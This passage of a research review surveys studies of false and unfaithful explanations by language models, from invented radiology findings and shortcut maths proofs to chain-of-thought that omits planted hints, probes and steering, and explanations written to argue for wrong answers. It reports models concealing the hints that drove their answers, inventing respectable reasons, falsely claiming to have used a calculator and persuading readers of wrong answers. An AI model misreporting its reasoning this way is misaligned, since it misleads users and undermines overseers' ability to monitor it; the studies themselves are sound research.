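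Examination questions also list the possible answers. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) gave the models no such list. They showed 180 hospital images to seven models and asked for the most likely diagnosis, once from the image alone and once with the patient's age, sex and symptoms. The models, which they used between December 2024 and March 2025, included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Two radiologists identified at least one finding that was not in the image in 74.4% of the 2,520 responses. The rate was lowest for Gemini 2.0, at 51.7%. Only 17.3% of the diagnoses were right, so at least three quarters of the responses with invented findings also had a wrong diagnosis.

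Two smaller studies found very different rates. For *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians graded explanations of electrocardiograms. They judged 23 of GPT-4o's 40 explanations completely incorrect (57.5%), and 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37 (54.1%). In *Performance of Large Language Models in Recognizing Brain MRI Sequences*, models had the simpler task of identifying the type of scan. Gemini 2.5 Pro supported its answers with invented details in 5 of 130 responses (3.8%), while GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus never did. In two of those five responses, Gemini answered correctly but added clinical details, such as low blood sugar, that the researchers had not mentioned.

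### Mathematical and scientific solutions

People who mark mathematics can apply a stricter standard, because a single invalid step breaks a derivation. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, collected solutions to 146 competition problems with definite answers from two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Graduate students with competition experience marked the solutions, and different people reviewed each marking over three rounds. The models got 117 answers right, but the students found sound reasoning behind only 58 of them. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning.

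Some of the rejected solutions contained calculation errors, which are false statements. In others, the model worked through a few examples, noticed a pattern and assumed it held in general. Every statement in such a solution may be true, including the general rule, but the examples do not prove the rule. The 50% figure therefore measures unsound reasoning, and the rate of hallucinated explanations could be much lower.

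Models also differ considerably in how often they give a correct final answer with an incorrect proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges graded more than 5,000 proofs by language models. When the researchers gave credit only for answers with a correct proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its score for final answers, but OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%.

More recent models still often reach right answers by shortcuts. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, some from competitions and some from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 8.2% of its right answers by a shortcut instead of the kind of derivation the problem was meant to test. The share was 21.0% for GPT-5.5, 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.1% for GPT-4.1, the weakest of the eleven.

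An explanation that uses a shortcut can still be good. One problem was to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, which showed that the primes were near 200,162, then tested the odd numbers in that region and multiplied the primes it found until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But the match proves that the answer is right, because a whole number can be broken down into primes in only one way. Their objection is stronger in other cases, such as when a model recalls a likely answer, checks that it fits some of the given conditions, and never rules out other answers that fit them equally well.

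The percentages come from a panel of three AI models. Ren and colleagues tested the panel on 300 solutions labelled by experts with PhDs, and it agreed with the experts about 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they had accepted. Because the panel missed more solutions than it wrongly flagged, Ren and colleagues treat their rates as minimums.

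That conclusion depends on how common shortcuts are. The experts found them in 35% of the 300 solutions, which Ren and colleagues had chosen so that many would contain shortcuts. If fewer than about 30% of solutions used shortcuts, a panel with the same error rates would wrongly flag more solutions than it missed, and the reported rate would be too high. The panel's false alarm rate must be lower on easy problems, though, because it flagged only 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems. The reported rates for individual models may therefore be too low or too high.

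### Explanations of sayings that do not exist

Some of the best-known false explanations came from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. In April 2025, people noticed that these summaries would explain sayings nobody had ever used. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) reported that users only had to type a nonsensical phrase followed by the word "meaning". Willison (2025) tried the made-up phrase "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", and Google's summary explained that a person, or in this case a swan, cannot stop a large destructive event, however harmless or well-intentioned. According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, another summary took "You can't lick a badger twice" to mean that you can't trick someone a second time.

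Both explanations are sensible guesses at what somebody might mean by these words, but they falsely present the phrases as existing sayings. A reader who had invented the phrase would notice this, but one who had seen it elsewhere and wanted to know its meaning might not.

These cases show that the error occurred, but not how often, because people share the funniest failures and not the searches that went well. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) describes an analysis of 4,326 searches, which found AI Overviews accurate 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. Google objected that one AI model had graded another, that some of the test's reference answers were wrong, and that the test questions differed from what people search for. The analysis measured the accuracy of the answers, not of the reasons given for them.

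### What the rates depend on

The rate for a single model can vary widely with the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented details in 4% of its responses about brain scans, but clinicians rejected 54% of its explanations of electrocardiograms as completely incorrect. Ren and colleagues' panel found shortcuts more often in solutions to harder problems. Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. These rates cover all solutions, whether or not the answers were right.

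The wording of the request also affects how often explanations are wrong. In the radiology study by von der Stück and colleagues, adding the patient's details reduced the share of responses with invented findings from 81% to 67%. When *CANDY* rephrased claims that had earlier led to errors as questions, GPT-4o's rate of invention fell to 14%. Ren and colleagues told three of the stronger models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. The share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 22.3% to as low as 6.9%, mostly because the models declined more often rather than finding more proper derivations.

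Newer versions of a model usually did better, but not always, so a rate measured on one version doesn't reliably predict the rate for the next. On a fixed set of problems, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 50.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Rates also depend on who checks the explanations. Jin and colleagues had a second physician grade 34 of GPT-4V's explanations. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the two physicians' agreement was 0.70 on the reasoning but only 0.47 on the image descriptions, where most of the faults were. Physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly also tended to find more faults in GPT-4V's explanations of its right answers. The correlation was very strong, at 0.92, but it is based on only nine specialties, each with different questions.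 If it reflects the physicians' skill, less expert checkers would have reported a lower rate of faults for the same explanations.

Most readers are less expert still, and they have no official answer or evidence to check an explanation against. Of these studies, the one by von der Stück and colleagues comes closest to testing what such readers could notice. For the 1,260 responses in which the models knew the patient's details, radiologists also judged whether the described findings would fit the stated diagnosis, regardless of whether they were in the image. The findings fitted in 885 responses (70%), and in 96% of those from Gemini 2.0. Since 849 of the 1,260 responses contained invented findings, at least 474 must have contained an invention and still fitted the diagnosis. In those cases, a reader without the image would have had no inconsistency to notice. The radiologists' judgements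 do not show whether such a reader would have believed the explanation.

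## Why models write false explanations

Faulty explanations and wrong answers tend to occur together, but counting them cannot show which caused which. The model that confirmed the murders in Jilin Province may have invented a police report first and based its answer on it, or it may have reached the answer "true" first and invented the report to support it. To find out, researchers have to change something, such as the reasoning text or the model's internal state, and see whether the answer changes too.

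### When a false explanation leads to a wrong answer

In *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on multiple-choice science questions, many with pictures. One question showed two magnets and asked whether they would attract or repel. The model received only the text, which did not say how the magnets were placed. It wrote that their south poles were closest to each other, so they would repel. In the picture, a north pole faced a south pole.

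The researchers sampled 50 of the model's errors and found hallucinated explanations like this one in 56% of them. When they gave the model numerical features extracted from the pictures, accuracy rose from 78.57% to 85.31%, and the model corrected 60.7% of the errors that had involved a hallucinated explanation. Giving it a caption instead raised accuracy only to 79.37%.

The experiment gives good evidence that the model made up details because it lacked the picture, but weaker evidence that those details caused the wrong answers. The system wrote the explanation in one step and chose the answer in another. Both steps received the picture features, so the answers could have improved even without better explanations. An earlier version that did everything in one step scored 81.63% when it gave only an answer, 69.32% when it explained first, and 69.68% when it explained afterwards. An explanation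 written after the answer cannot affect it, yet explaining afterwards lowered accuracy almost as much as explaining first.

*PHRBENCH* (2026) tests what false premises do to larger models. Each of its 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming comes with added background information, in one true version and several that contain a false statement. Accuracy across 18 models was 7.7 percentage points lower on average with the false background. GPT-5.2 dropped the most, from 61.6% to 44.7%. Most responses either accepted the false statement or worked around it. The share that explicitly corrected it ranged from 2% for GLM-4-9B to 39% for Qwen3-235B. But the researchers supplied the false statements, and a model might treat false statements it generated itself differently.

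Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, came closer to testing that by editing reasoning that models had written themselves. They used five open models that are small by current standards, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, including whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima.

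Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each model and kind of question, and had GPT-5 slightly alter the reasoning so that it implied the wrong answer without stating it. The model then gave its answer after the altered text. Depending on the model, 52% to 78% of answers changed on questions about anachronisms, and 10% to 38% changed on questions about whether a behaviour was socially acceptable. Only the reasoning had been altered, so these results show that a false explanation can cause a wrong answer.

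When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning about anachronisms with an ellipsis, at most 14% of the answers changed. The models could evidently reach most of their answers without the reasoning, but they often changed an answer when the reasoning supported a different one.

### When the answer comes first

Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer and then generates a false explanation to support it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked long-outdated versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745. But 9,677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. When the researchers asked GPT-4 separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it correctly answered that it is not.

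The researchers built two more sets of questions on the same plan. One asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The other listed 12 flights and asked whether a traveller could use them to get from one city to another. They chose the questions so that supporting a wrong answer would require a particular kind of false claim: an invented factorization, a senator who had not attended the college, or a flight that was not on the list. Whenever a model answered wrongly, they extracted the claim and asked the same model about it in a new session.

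| Questions (500 in each set) | ChatGPT: wrong answers | Supporting claims it later rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | Supporting claims it later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 339 | 125 (37%) | 374 | 346 (93%) |
| Senators | 153 | 98 (64%) | 435 | 323 (74%) |
| Flights | 410 | 396 (97%) | 442 | 417 (94%) |

On average, ChatGPT rejected about two-thirds of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so many of these hallucinations did not come from a lack of knowledge. A tendency to say no could explain the results on prime numbers, where the right answer to every checking question was no, but not the results on senators and flights, where the models' original mistake was to say yes.

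Zhang and colleagues attribute the false claims to the models answering before they explained. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. Testing whether a large number is prime takes more steps than a model can complete before its first word, so that word is partly a guess. The model then predicts the rest of its response from text that includes this guess, and a natural continuation of "No, 9677 is not prime" is a pair of factors.

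If this is right, a model should do better when it reasons before answering. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions cut GPT-4's average error rate from 83% to 4%, and ChatGPT's from 60% to 9%. The models could still make a mistake partway through the reasoning and build on it. In 55 of its 58 remaining errors, GPT-4 had used a claim that it rejected when asked separately.

Asking a model to check its own claim in a new session can expose some hallucinations, but it isn't reliable. ChatGPT failed to reject 63% of its false factorizations. It also failed to reject an invented case when a New York lawyer asked whether the case was real.

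### Hints that the explanation leaves out

A cue in the prompt can also determine a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Turpin, Michael and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their step-by-step reasoning.

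Chen, Benton and colleagues extended the test to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggestion and information hidden in metadata. According to Young, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, though Cox and colleagues summarize the same study as finding acknowledgement in less than 20%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

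Young repeated the test on 12 open models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. But the rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Estimates of how often models mention the hints they use also depend on which text researchers examine. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning trace with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced an open model. Both mentioned the hint in 32.4% of cases, only the trace did in 55.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. Someone who reads only the visible answer would miss most of the mentions. The comparison relies on keywords, so some traces may mention the hint but not its effect on the answer.

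Leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful to the process, but not necessarily hallucinated.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted the cause of a model's answer into its reasoning trace. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 requests had an expected item, in this case Einstein, which appeared in more than 99% of the models' normal lists. They then began the trace with an instruction to leave that item out. Some instructions gave a mild reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had exploited Einstein's name. Others gave an outrageous reason, such as that Einstein was human and the model hated humans.

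When the outrageous reason was planted, R1 included the expected item in only 26% of its lists, and each Qwen model included it in about 8%. This is further evidence that a trace can shape the answer. The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. The table shows how often the models gave the planted reason as their own.

| Model | Outrageous reason | Mild reason |
|---|---|---|
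| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

When models didn't report the planted reason, they typically invented a more respectable one, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists who deserve a mention. Qwen3-235B usually reported the mild reason, so it could report planted text. It reported the outrageous reason much less often, which suggests that it avoided repeating something offensive, perhaps because its training discouraged such statements.

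The figures for R1 may be too low. The researchers describe asking the follow-up question after every list, but R1 had still included the expected item in 26% of lists with the outrageous reason and 44% with the mild one. In those cases, the question's premise that R1 had left the item out was false.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

In these experiments, researchers inferred what happened inside a model from the text it wrote. Cox and colleagues also measured the models' internal states to find out whether they contained an answer before the reasoning began.

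Their prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". As a model processes the final colon, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers representing the text so far. Call this list *x*. Cox and colleagues recorded *x* for 500 training questions of each kind and let the model finish its reasoning and answer. They then averaged the lists for the questions it had answered "yes", averaged those for the questions it had answered "no", and subtracted:

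*w* = (average *x* for "yes") − (average *x* for "no")

The result, *w*, is a direction that points from "no" towards "yes". To predict the answer to a new question, they measured how closely its *x* lines up with that direction:

*s* = (*x* · *w*) / (|*x*| |*w*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products, and the bottom divides by their lengths. This simple detector is called a probe. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 3) for "no". Then *w* is (2, −2). A new question with *x* = (4, 2) scores 0.32, which suggests "yes", and one with *x* = (2, 4) scores −0.32, which suggests "no".

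Cox and colleagues tested the probes on 500 further questions of each kind. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the range across the five models and the results of removing or altering the reasoning.

| Kind of question | AUC of the probe | Answers changed when reasoning was removed | Answers changed when reasoning was altered |
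|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, the probe could predict the model's answer almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning. It did worst on logic problems, such as working out the order of three books on a shelf. Reasoning also improved accuracy most on these problems, raising Gemma 2 9B's score from 65.4% to 89.6%. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models worked out these answers while reasoning. But removing the reasoning changed few of the answers to logic problems, so the models may have had some of them before reasoning, in a form that the probe could not detect.

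### Pushing a model towards the wrong answer

A probe can predict an answer without having found its cause. A barometer predicts rain, but moving its needle does not change the weather. Cox and colleagues therefore changed the internal state, a technique called steering. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and, at each token it wrote, added a multiple of *w*:

new *x* = *x* + *αw*

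A positive *α* pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". With the two-number lists, adding *w* once to *x* = (2, 4) gives (4, 2), which turns a "no" into a "yes". The researchers tried strengths from 2 to 20 in each direction.

Any large disturbance might make a model answer wrongly, so they also needed a control. For each control question, they picked a random direction perpendicular to *w* and of the same length. In the example, adding one such direction, (2, 2), to (2, 4) gives (4, 6), which still scores below zero, so the answer remains "no".

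Steering along *w* changed more answers than the control did in every combination of model and question type. The control also changed many answers, with the rate generally levelling off near 50%, as one would expect if a badly disturbed model started guessing between two options. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, where random steering changed fewer answers.

In one sports question, a model had to decide whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. Without intervention, it stated a true premise and correctly answered no. When Cox and colleagues pushed it towards "yes" with *α* = 8, it wrote "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and concluded that the sentence was plausible. They had pushed the model only towards an answer, and it produced a false fact that justified that answer.

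They sorted the reasoning behind such wrong answers by whether all its premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them.

| | The conclusion follows | The conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises are true** | *Sound reasoning*, which should not occur with a wrong answer | *Non-entailment*: a sports car is older than a jeep, which is older than a wagon, so the sports car is the newest |
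| **At least one premise is false** | *Confabulation*: Messi is a basketball player, so the sentence is plausible | *Hallucination*: a false premise, followed by a conclusion that it would not support anyway |

The paper uses "hallucination" much more narrowly than usual. The false claim about Messi's sport would count as a hallucination under almost any other definition, but the paper calls it a confabulation because the conclusion follows from it. By the usual definition, both lower cells contain hallucinated explanations.

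Cox and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5-mini, to sort the explanations. It classified 47 of 200 sampled cases as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, 108 as "hallucination" and 5 as sound, so 155 of the explanations (78%) contained a false premise. When it sorted the same cases again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label, but this measures only its consistency. If the answers were really wrong, the five "sound" labels must be mistakes. The proportions are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because incoherent reasoning became more common as the researchers pushed harder.

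The confabulations are hard to explain as a general breakdown, because a model needs some working ability to choose a false premise that fits its conclusion. Non-entailment, where the answer doesn't follow from the written reasoning, suggests that steering can also change the answer without acting through that reasoning. But Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its answer, so part of the effect may have been just to make the word "yes" or "no" more likely. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer to separate the two effects.

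It is also unclear whether the results apply to models trained to reason at length. Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and even there steering changed hardly more answers than the control did. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models depend more on what they write in the reasoning trace, but testing one model with one steering method is not enough to settle the question.

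### How Claude really adds

In each of these experiments, something biased the model towards an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59 even though its answer was right and nothing had biased it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from 30 million "features", many of which represent a recognizable idea. They then worked out which features contributed to the answer.

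One of the two parallel calculations put the sum near 92, and the other gave its last digit as 5. The researchers found the same features active in the conversation where Claude said it had carried the 1.

Their explanation is that Claude learned to describe addition separately from learning to add. It learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, most of which presumably use the method taught in school. Its ability to add came from training that adjusted its internal workings, and nobody described those workings to it. If so, a model can misreport its process even when it has nothing to defend, because it writes the explanation that people usually give.

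Lindsey and colleagues also describe the harder problem on which Claude worked backwards from a hint. Claude had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot readily calculate, and multiply it by 5. The user mentioned having got 4, and Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. (The actual value is about 0.76 in radians and 0.92 in degrees.) When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Claude became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the number in the hint, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the new number. Without a hint, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have.

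These examples show that such things happen, but not how often. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the examples from those successes. The substitute model also reproduces the original imperfectly, so they checked the cosine case by intervening in Claude itself.

### Explanations that help predict what a model will do

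Tests with planted hints and steering show that explanations can fail, but they don't measure how informative explanations usually are. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the newest models follow such hints less often, which makes the tests less useful. They propose testing instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, as it should if it reveals how the model makes decisions.

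Suppose a model answers that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second patient is identical but younger. If the explanation emphasized age, an observer might predict that the model will change its answer, and can then check whether it does. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases like this from real datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Five other language models acted as observers and made each prediction with and without the explanation.

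They measured the gain as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 33%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. Accuracy itself rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

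Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even if its writer had no access to the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's.

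This result counts against Sarkar's claim that models cannot explain themselves, because their explanations seem to carry some information that an outsider lacks. But the advantage is small. Other models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on special knowledge of the process.

In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Gains were lowest on such moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest on diabetes, at 42.8%.

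Another approach is to ask a model to identify the evidence behind its own answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited a text to try to change their own prediction, and the researchers checked whether it changed. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Such a trend must level off eventually, and Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between size and gain among the leading commercial models.

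An explanation can pass these tests and still be hallucinated. If a model uses the false premise that high blood pressure protects the heart to assess every patient, and includes it in its explanation, the explanation will help an observer predict the model's answers but will misinform the patient.

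## Whether readers rate false explanations as factual

A false explanation misinforms a patient only if the patient believes it. To find out whether people believe explanations, researchers usually ask them to rate factual correctness on a scale, and the ratings tend to be high. But high ratings alone do not show that readers are poor judges. Suppose readers give false explanations an average of 4.0 out of 5. If they give true ones 4.8, they have noticed a difference. If they give true ones 4.0 as well, they have not. The useful quantity is

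tracking = average rating of true explanations − average rating of false explanations

To measure whether readers rate false explanations as factual, researchers need to have them rate both true and false explanations, and to know independently which are false. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) used this design for chatbot answers. In the study, 419 people judged answers that were genuine, slightly hallucinated or heavily hallucinated, with or without a warning. Most studies of explanations lack at least one part of this design.

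### Explanations of wrong answers

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told ChatGPT to convince people of a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The question was what the government sometimes has too much of, and the options were Canada, trouble, city, control and water. The correct answer in the key was control, but ChatGPT was told to argue for trouble. It wrote that the government sometimes has too much trouble dealing with issues and conflicts, that this can impede progress, and that trouble was definitely the correct option.

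The researchers collected explanations like this for 500 commonsense questions from now long-outdated versions of GPT-4, Claude and ChatGPT. For each question, they picked a wrong answer that they considered only slightly worse than the right one. They then hired people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to rate how convincing the wrong answer was before and after reading the explanation. The raters also scored the explanation's fluency and factual correctness. Three people rated each explanation, using only the scores 1, 3 and 5.

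| Model | Answer convincing, before | Answer convincing, after | Rise | Explanation factually correct | Explanation fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | 0.57 | 4.68 | 4.85 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | 0.06 | 3.86 | 4.55 |
| ChatGPT | 3.74 | 3.84 | 0.10 | 4.04 | 4.46 |

The scale has only those three points, so an average of 4.68 means that at least 84% of the ratings for GPT-4 were 5. The explanations seem to have made wrong answers more convincing, since all three rises are statistically significant.

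The first column of scores casts doubt on the size of the difference. The raters gave those scores before reading any explanation, and the answers were to the same 500 questions, so the three averages should be about equal. Instead they range from 2.96 to 3.74, a gap of 0.78, which is larger than the largest rise. GPT-4's answers scored lower with an explanation than the other two models' answers did without one. The raters in each batch evidently used the scale differently, and Ajwani and colleagues report poor agreement between raters in general. Comparing scores before and after within a batch avoids this problem, but no group rated the answers twice without reading an explanation in between. Part of a rise as small as 0.06 could therefore come from raters reconsidering their scores or guessing what the researchers expected.

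The ratings of factual correctness have a different weakness, because nobody checked whether the explanations were false. Governments do have trouble dealing with conflicts, and this can impede progress, so the only clear falsehood in ChatGPT's explanation is that the option is definitely correct. A rater who gave it 5 for its facts was generous but reasonable. The 4.68 therefore measures how factual people find GPT-4's explanations of wrong answers, and an unknown share of those explanations contained no false statement apart from the conclusion.

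The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to look for ten persuasion strategies. In GPT-4's explanations of commonsense answers, the most common strategy was to stress the advantages of the wrong answer over the others, which GPT-4 Turbo detected in 90 of 100 explanations. It detected selective evidence in 79, selective presentation of facts in 67, detailed imaginary scenarios in 63, logical fallacies in 11 and appeals to authority in 5. An explanation that misleads by selection leaves out the facts that count against it, so a rater who looks for false statements will find none to mark down.

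A second task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which counts as "neutral". The models' explanations mostly changed the question. In one example, the first sentence described two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water, and the second said that two boys were throwing pebbles into water. The second clearly follows from the first, but GPT-4's explanation for "neutral" was that the second sentence did not mention the clothes or the path. That misstates what "neutral" means. GPT-4 Turbo classified more than 90% of the explanations for this task as reframing the question in this way. Ajwani and colleagues collected human ratings only for the commonsense questions, so their study does not show whether readers noticed.

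The prompt probably encouraged some of these strategies, because it told the models to convince the audience that the wrong option was definitely correct and not to acknowledge that other options were possible. Other prompts had similar effects, but only if they also told the model to convince people. The researchers did not look for the strategies in explanations of right answers, but they expect they would appear there too. If so, readers could not use them to tell false explanations from true ones.

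### Why explanations of right answers are a poor comparison

A score of 4.68 is hard to interpret without knowing how the same raters score explanations of right answers. Ajwani and colleagues cite an earlier study as finding that people rate explanations about equally for factuality and other qualities whether or not the problem is "correct". In that study, *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues gave GPT-3 the correct answer every time and asked it only for an explanation, so their raters never read an explanation of a wrong answer. They did separate the questions GPT-3 would have answered correctly from those it would have got wrong, and found that it could explain the correct answer competitively in both cases.

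They made this choice because, in pilot studies, they found it hard to avoid bias against an explanation when they disagreed with the answer it supported. The same bias could affect any study in which raters see the answer and the explanation together. If raters mark down an explanation because they reject its answer, their factuality scores partly measure what they already knew. Readers who know the right answer would then seem better at detecting false explanations than readers who don't, even if they hadn't checked a single claim.

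Wiegreffe and colleagues had three crowdworkers rate each explanation on seven qualities. GPT-3's explanations scored close to the top for factuality, and on commonsense questions they scored significantly higher than human-written explanations in existing datasets. They scored much lower for supporting the answer and for containing new information. For example, GPT-3 explained that applying for a job can lead to being employed, "which is a positive outcome". This is true but adds little to the answer, and an explanation that says so little has few chances to be wrong.

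Raters' overall acceptance of an explanation also correlated more strongly with its grammar (0.31) than with its factuality (0.17). Almost every explanation scored high for factuality, and scores that vary so little can't correlate strongly with acceptance. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that raters cared less about facts than about grammar.

*Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks* (Mishra, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer model, GPT-3.5, and also used only right answers for its main comparisons. The researchers gave the model facts from a database and had it explain another program's answers. Crowdworkers preferred its explanations to human-written ones 67.2% of the time, though they rated the two about equally factual. The researchers had told the crowdworkers to treat the program's answer as correct even if they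 disagreed with it. This removes the bias that Wiegreffe and colleagues noticed, but it means the comparisons can't show how readers react to a wrong answer.

Mishra and colleagues then ran a small study that did include wrong answers. They recruited 22 people inside an industrial research laboratory and gave each 15 questions on common sense and elementary science. After answering each question, participants saw the program's answer and GPT-3.5's explanation of it, and rated the explanation from 1 (actively misleading) to 7 (helpful). The program was right about 66% of the time for half of the participants and 90% of the time for the other half.

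The participants agreed with the program 67% and 86% of the time. These figures are close to its real accuracy, so the participants probably recognized most of its mistakes, whether or not it gave an explanation. Those who saw more mistakes gave lower ratings even to explanations of answers they agreed with, and afterwards they reported less confidence in the explanations in general.

These readers were hard to fool, but the conditions favoured them. They had chosen an answer before they saw the program's, and people get such questions right about 90% of the time. They also rated explanations for helpfulness rather than accuracy, so a participant could have given 1 to an entirely true explanation. The result suggests that readers who can answer a question themselves do not need to check the explanation, but it is little evidence about readers who ask because they do not know the answer.

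The loss of trust gives developers a reason to hide mistakes. Mishra and colleagues had a second model answer each question and withheld the explanation when the two models disagreed. This caught 58% of the wrong answers to common-sense questions and 71% of those to science questions. They warn that users who see fewer mistakes may trust the remaining ones too readily.

### Reasons that a model made up on request

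Researchers can also obtain explanations known to be false by asking a model for them. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being news reporters who used AI assistants to choose headlines. The participants read headline suggestions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written in eleven styles. Some styles included reasons before or after the headline, others included none, and two included a deliberately false justification.

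Participants first scored each response separately, rating from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it made sense, that it helped them decide on a headline, and that they trusted the assistant. The style of the response made no significant difference to any of the three scores, and the average was close to 4. Participants then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness, and they placed the false justifications below the other responses that gave reasons. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people may recognize misleading responses when they can compare them, but are poor at detecting deception in a single response.

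The contrast between the two tests matters because a user normally sees one explanation at a time. The conclusion about deception is less secure, since none of the three statements was about factual accuracy. A reader who wasn't fooled by a silly reason for a good headline could still agree that the response made sense and was useful.

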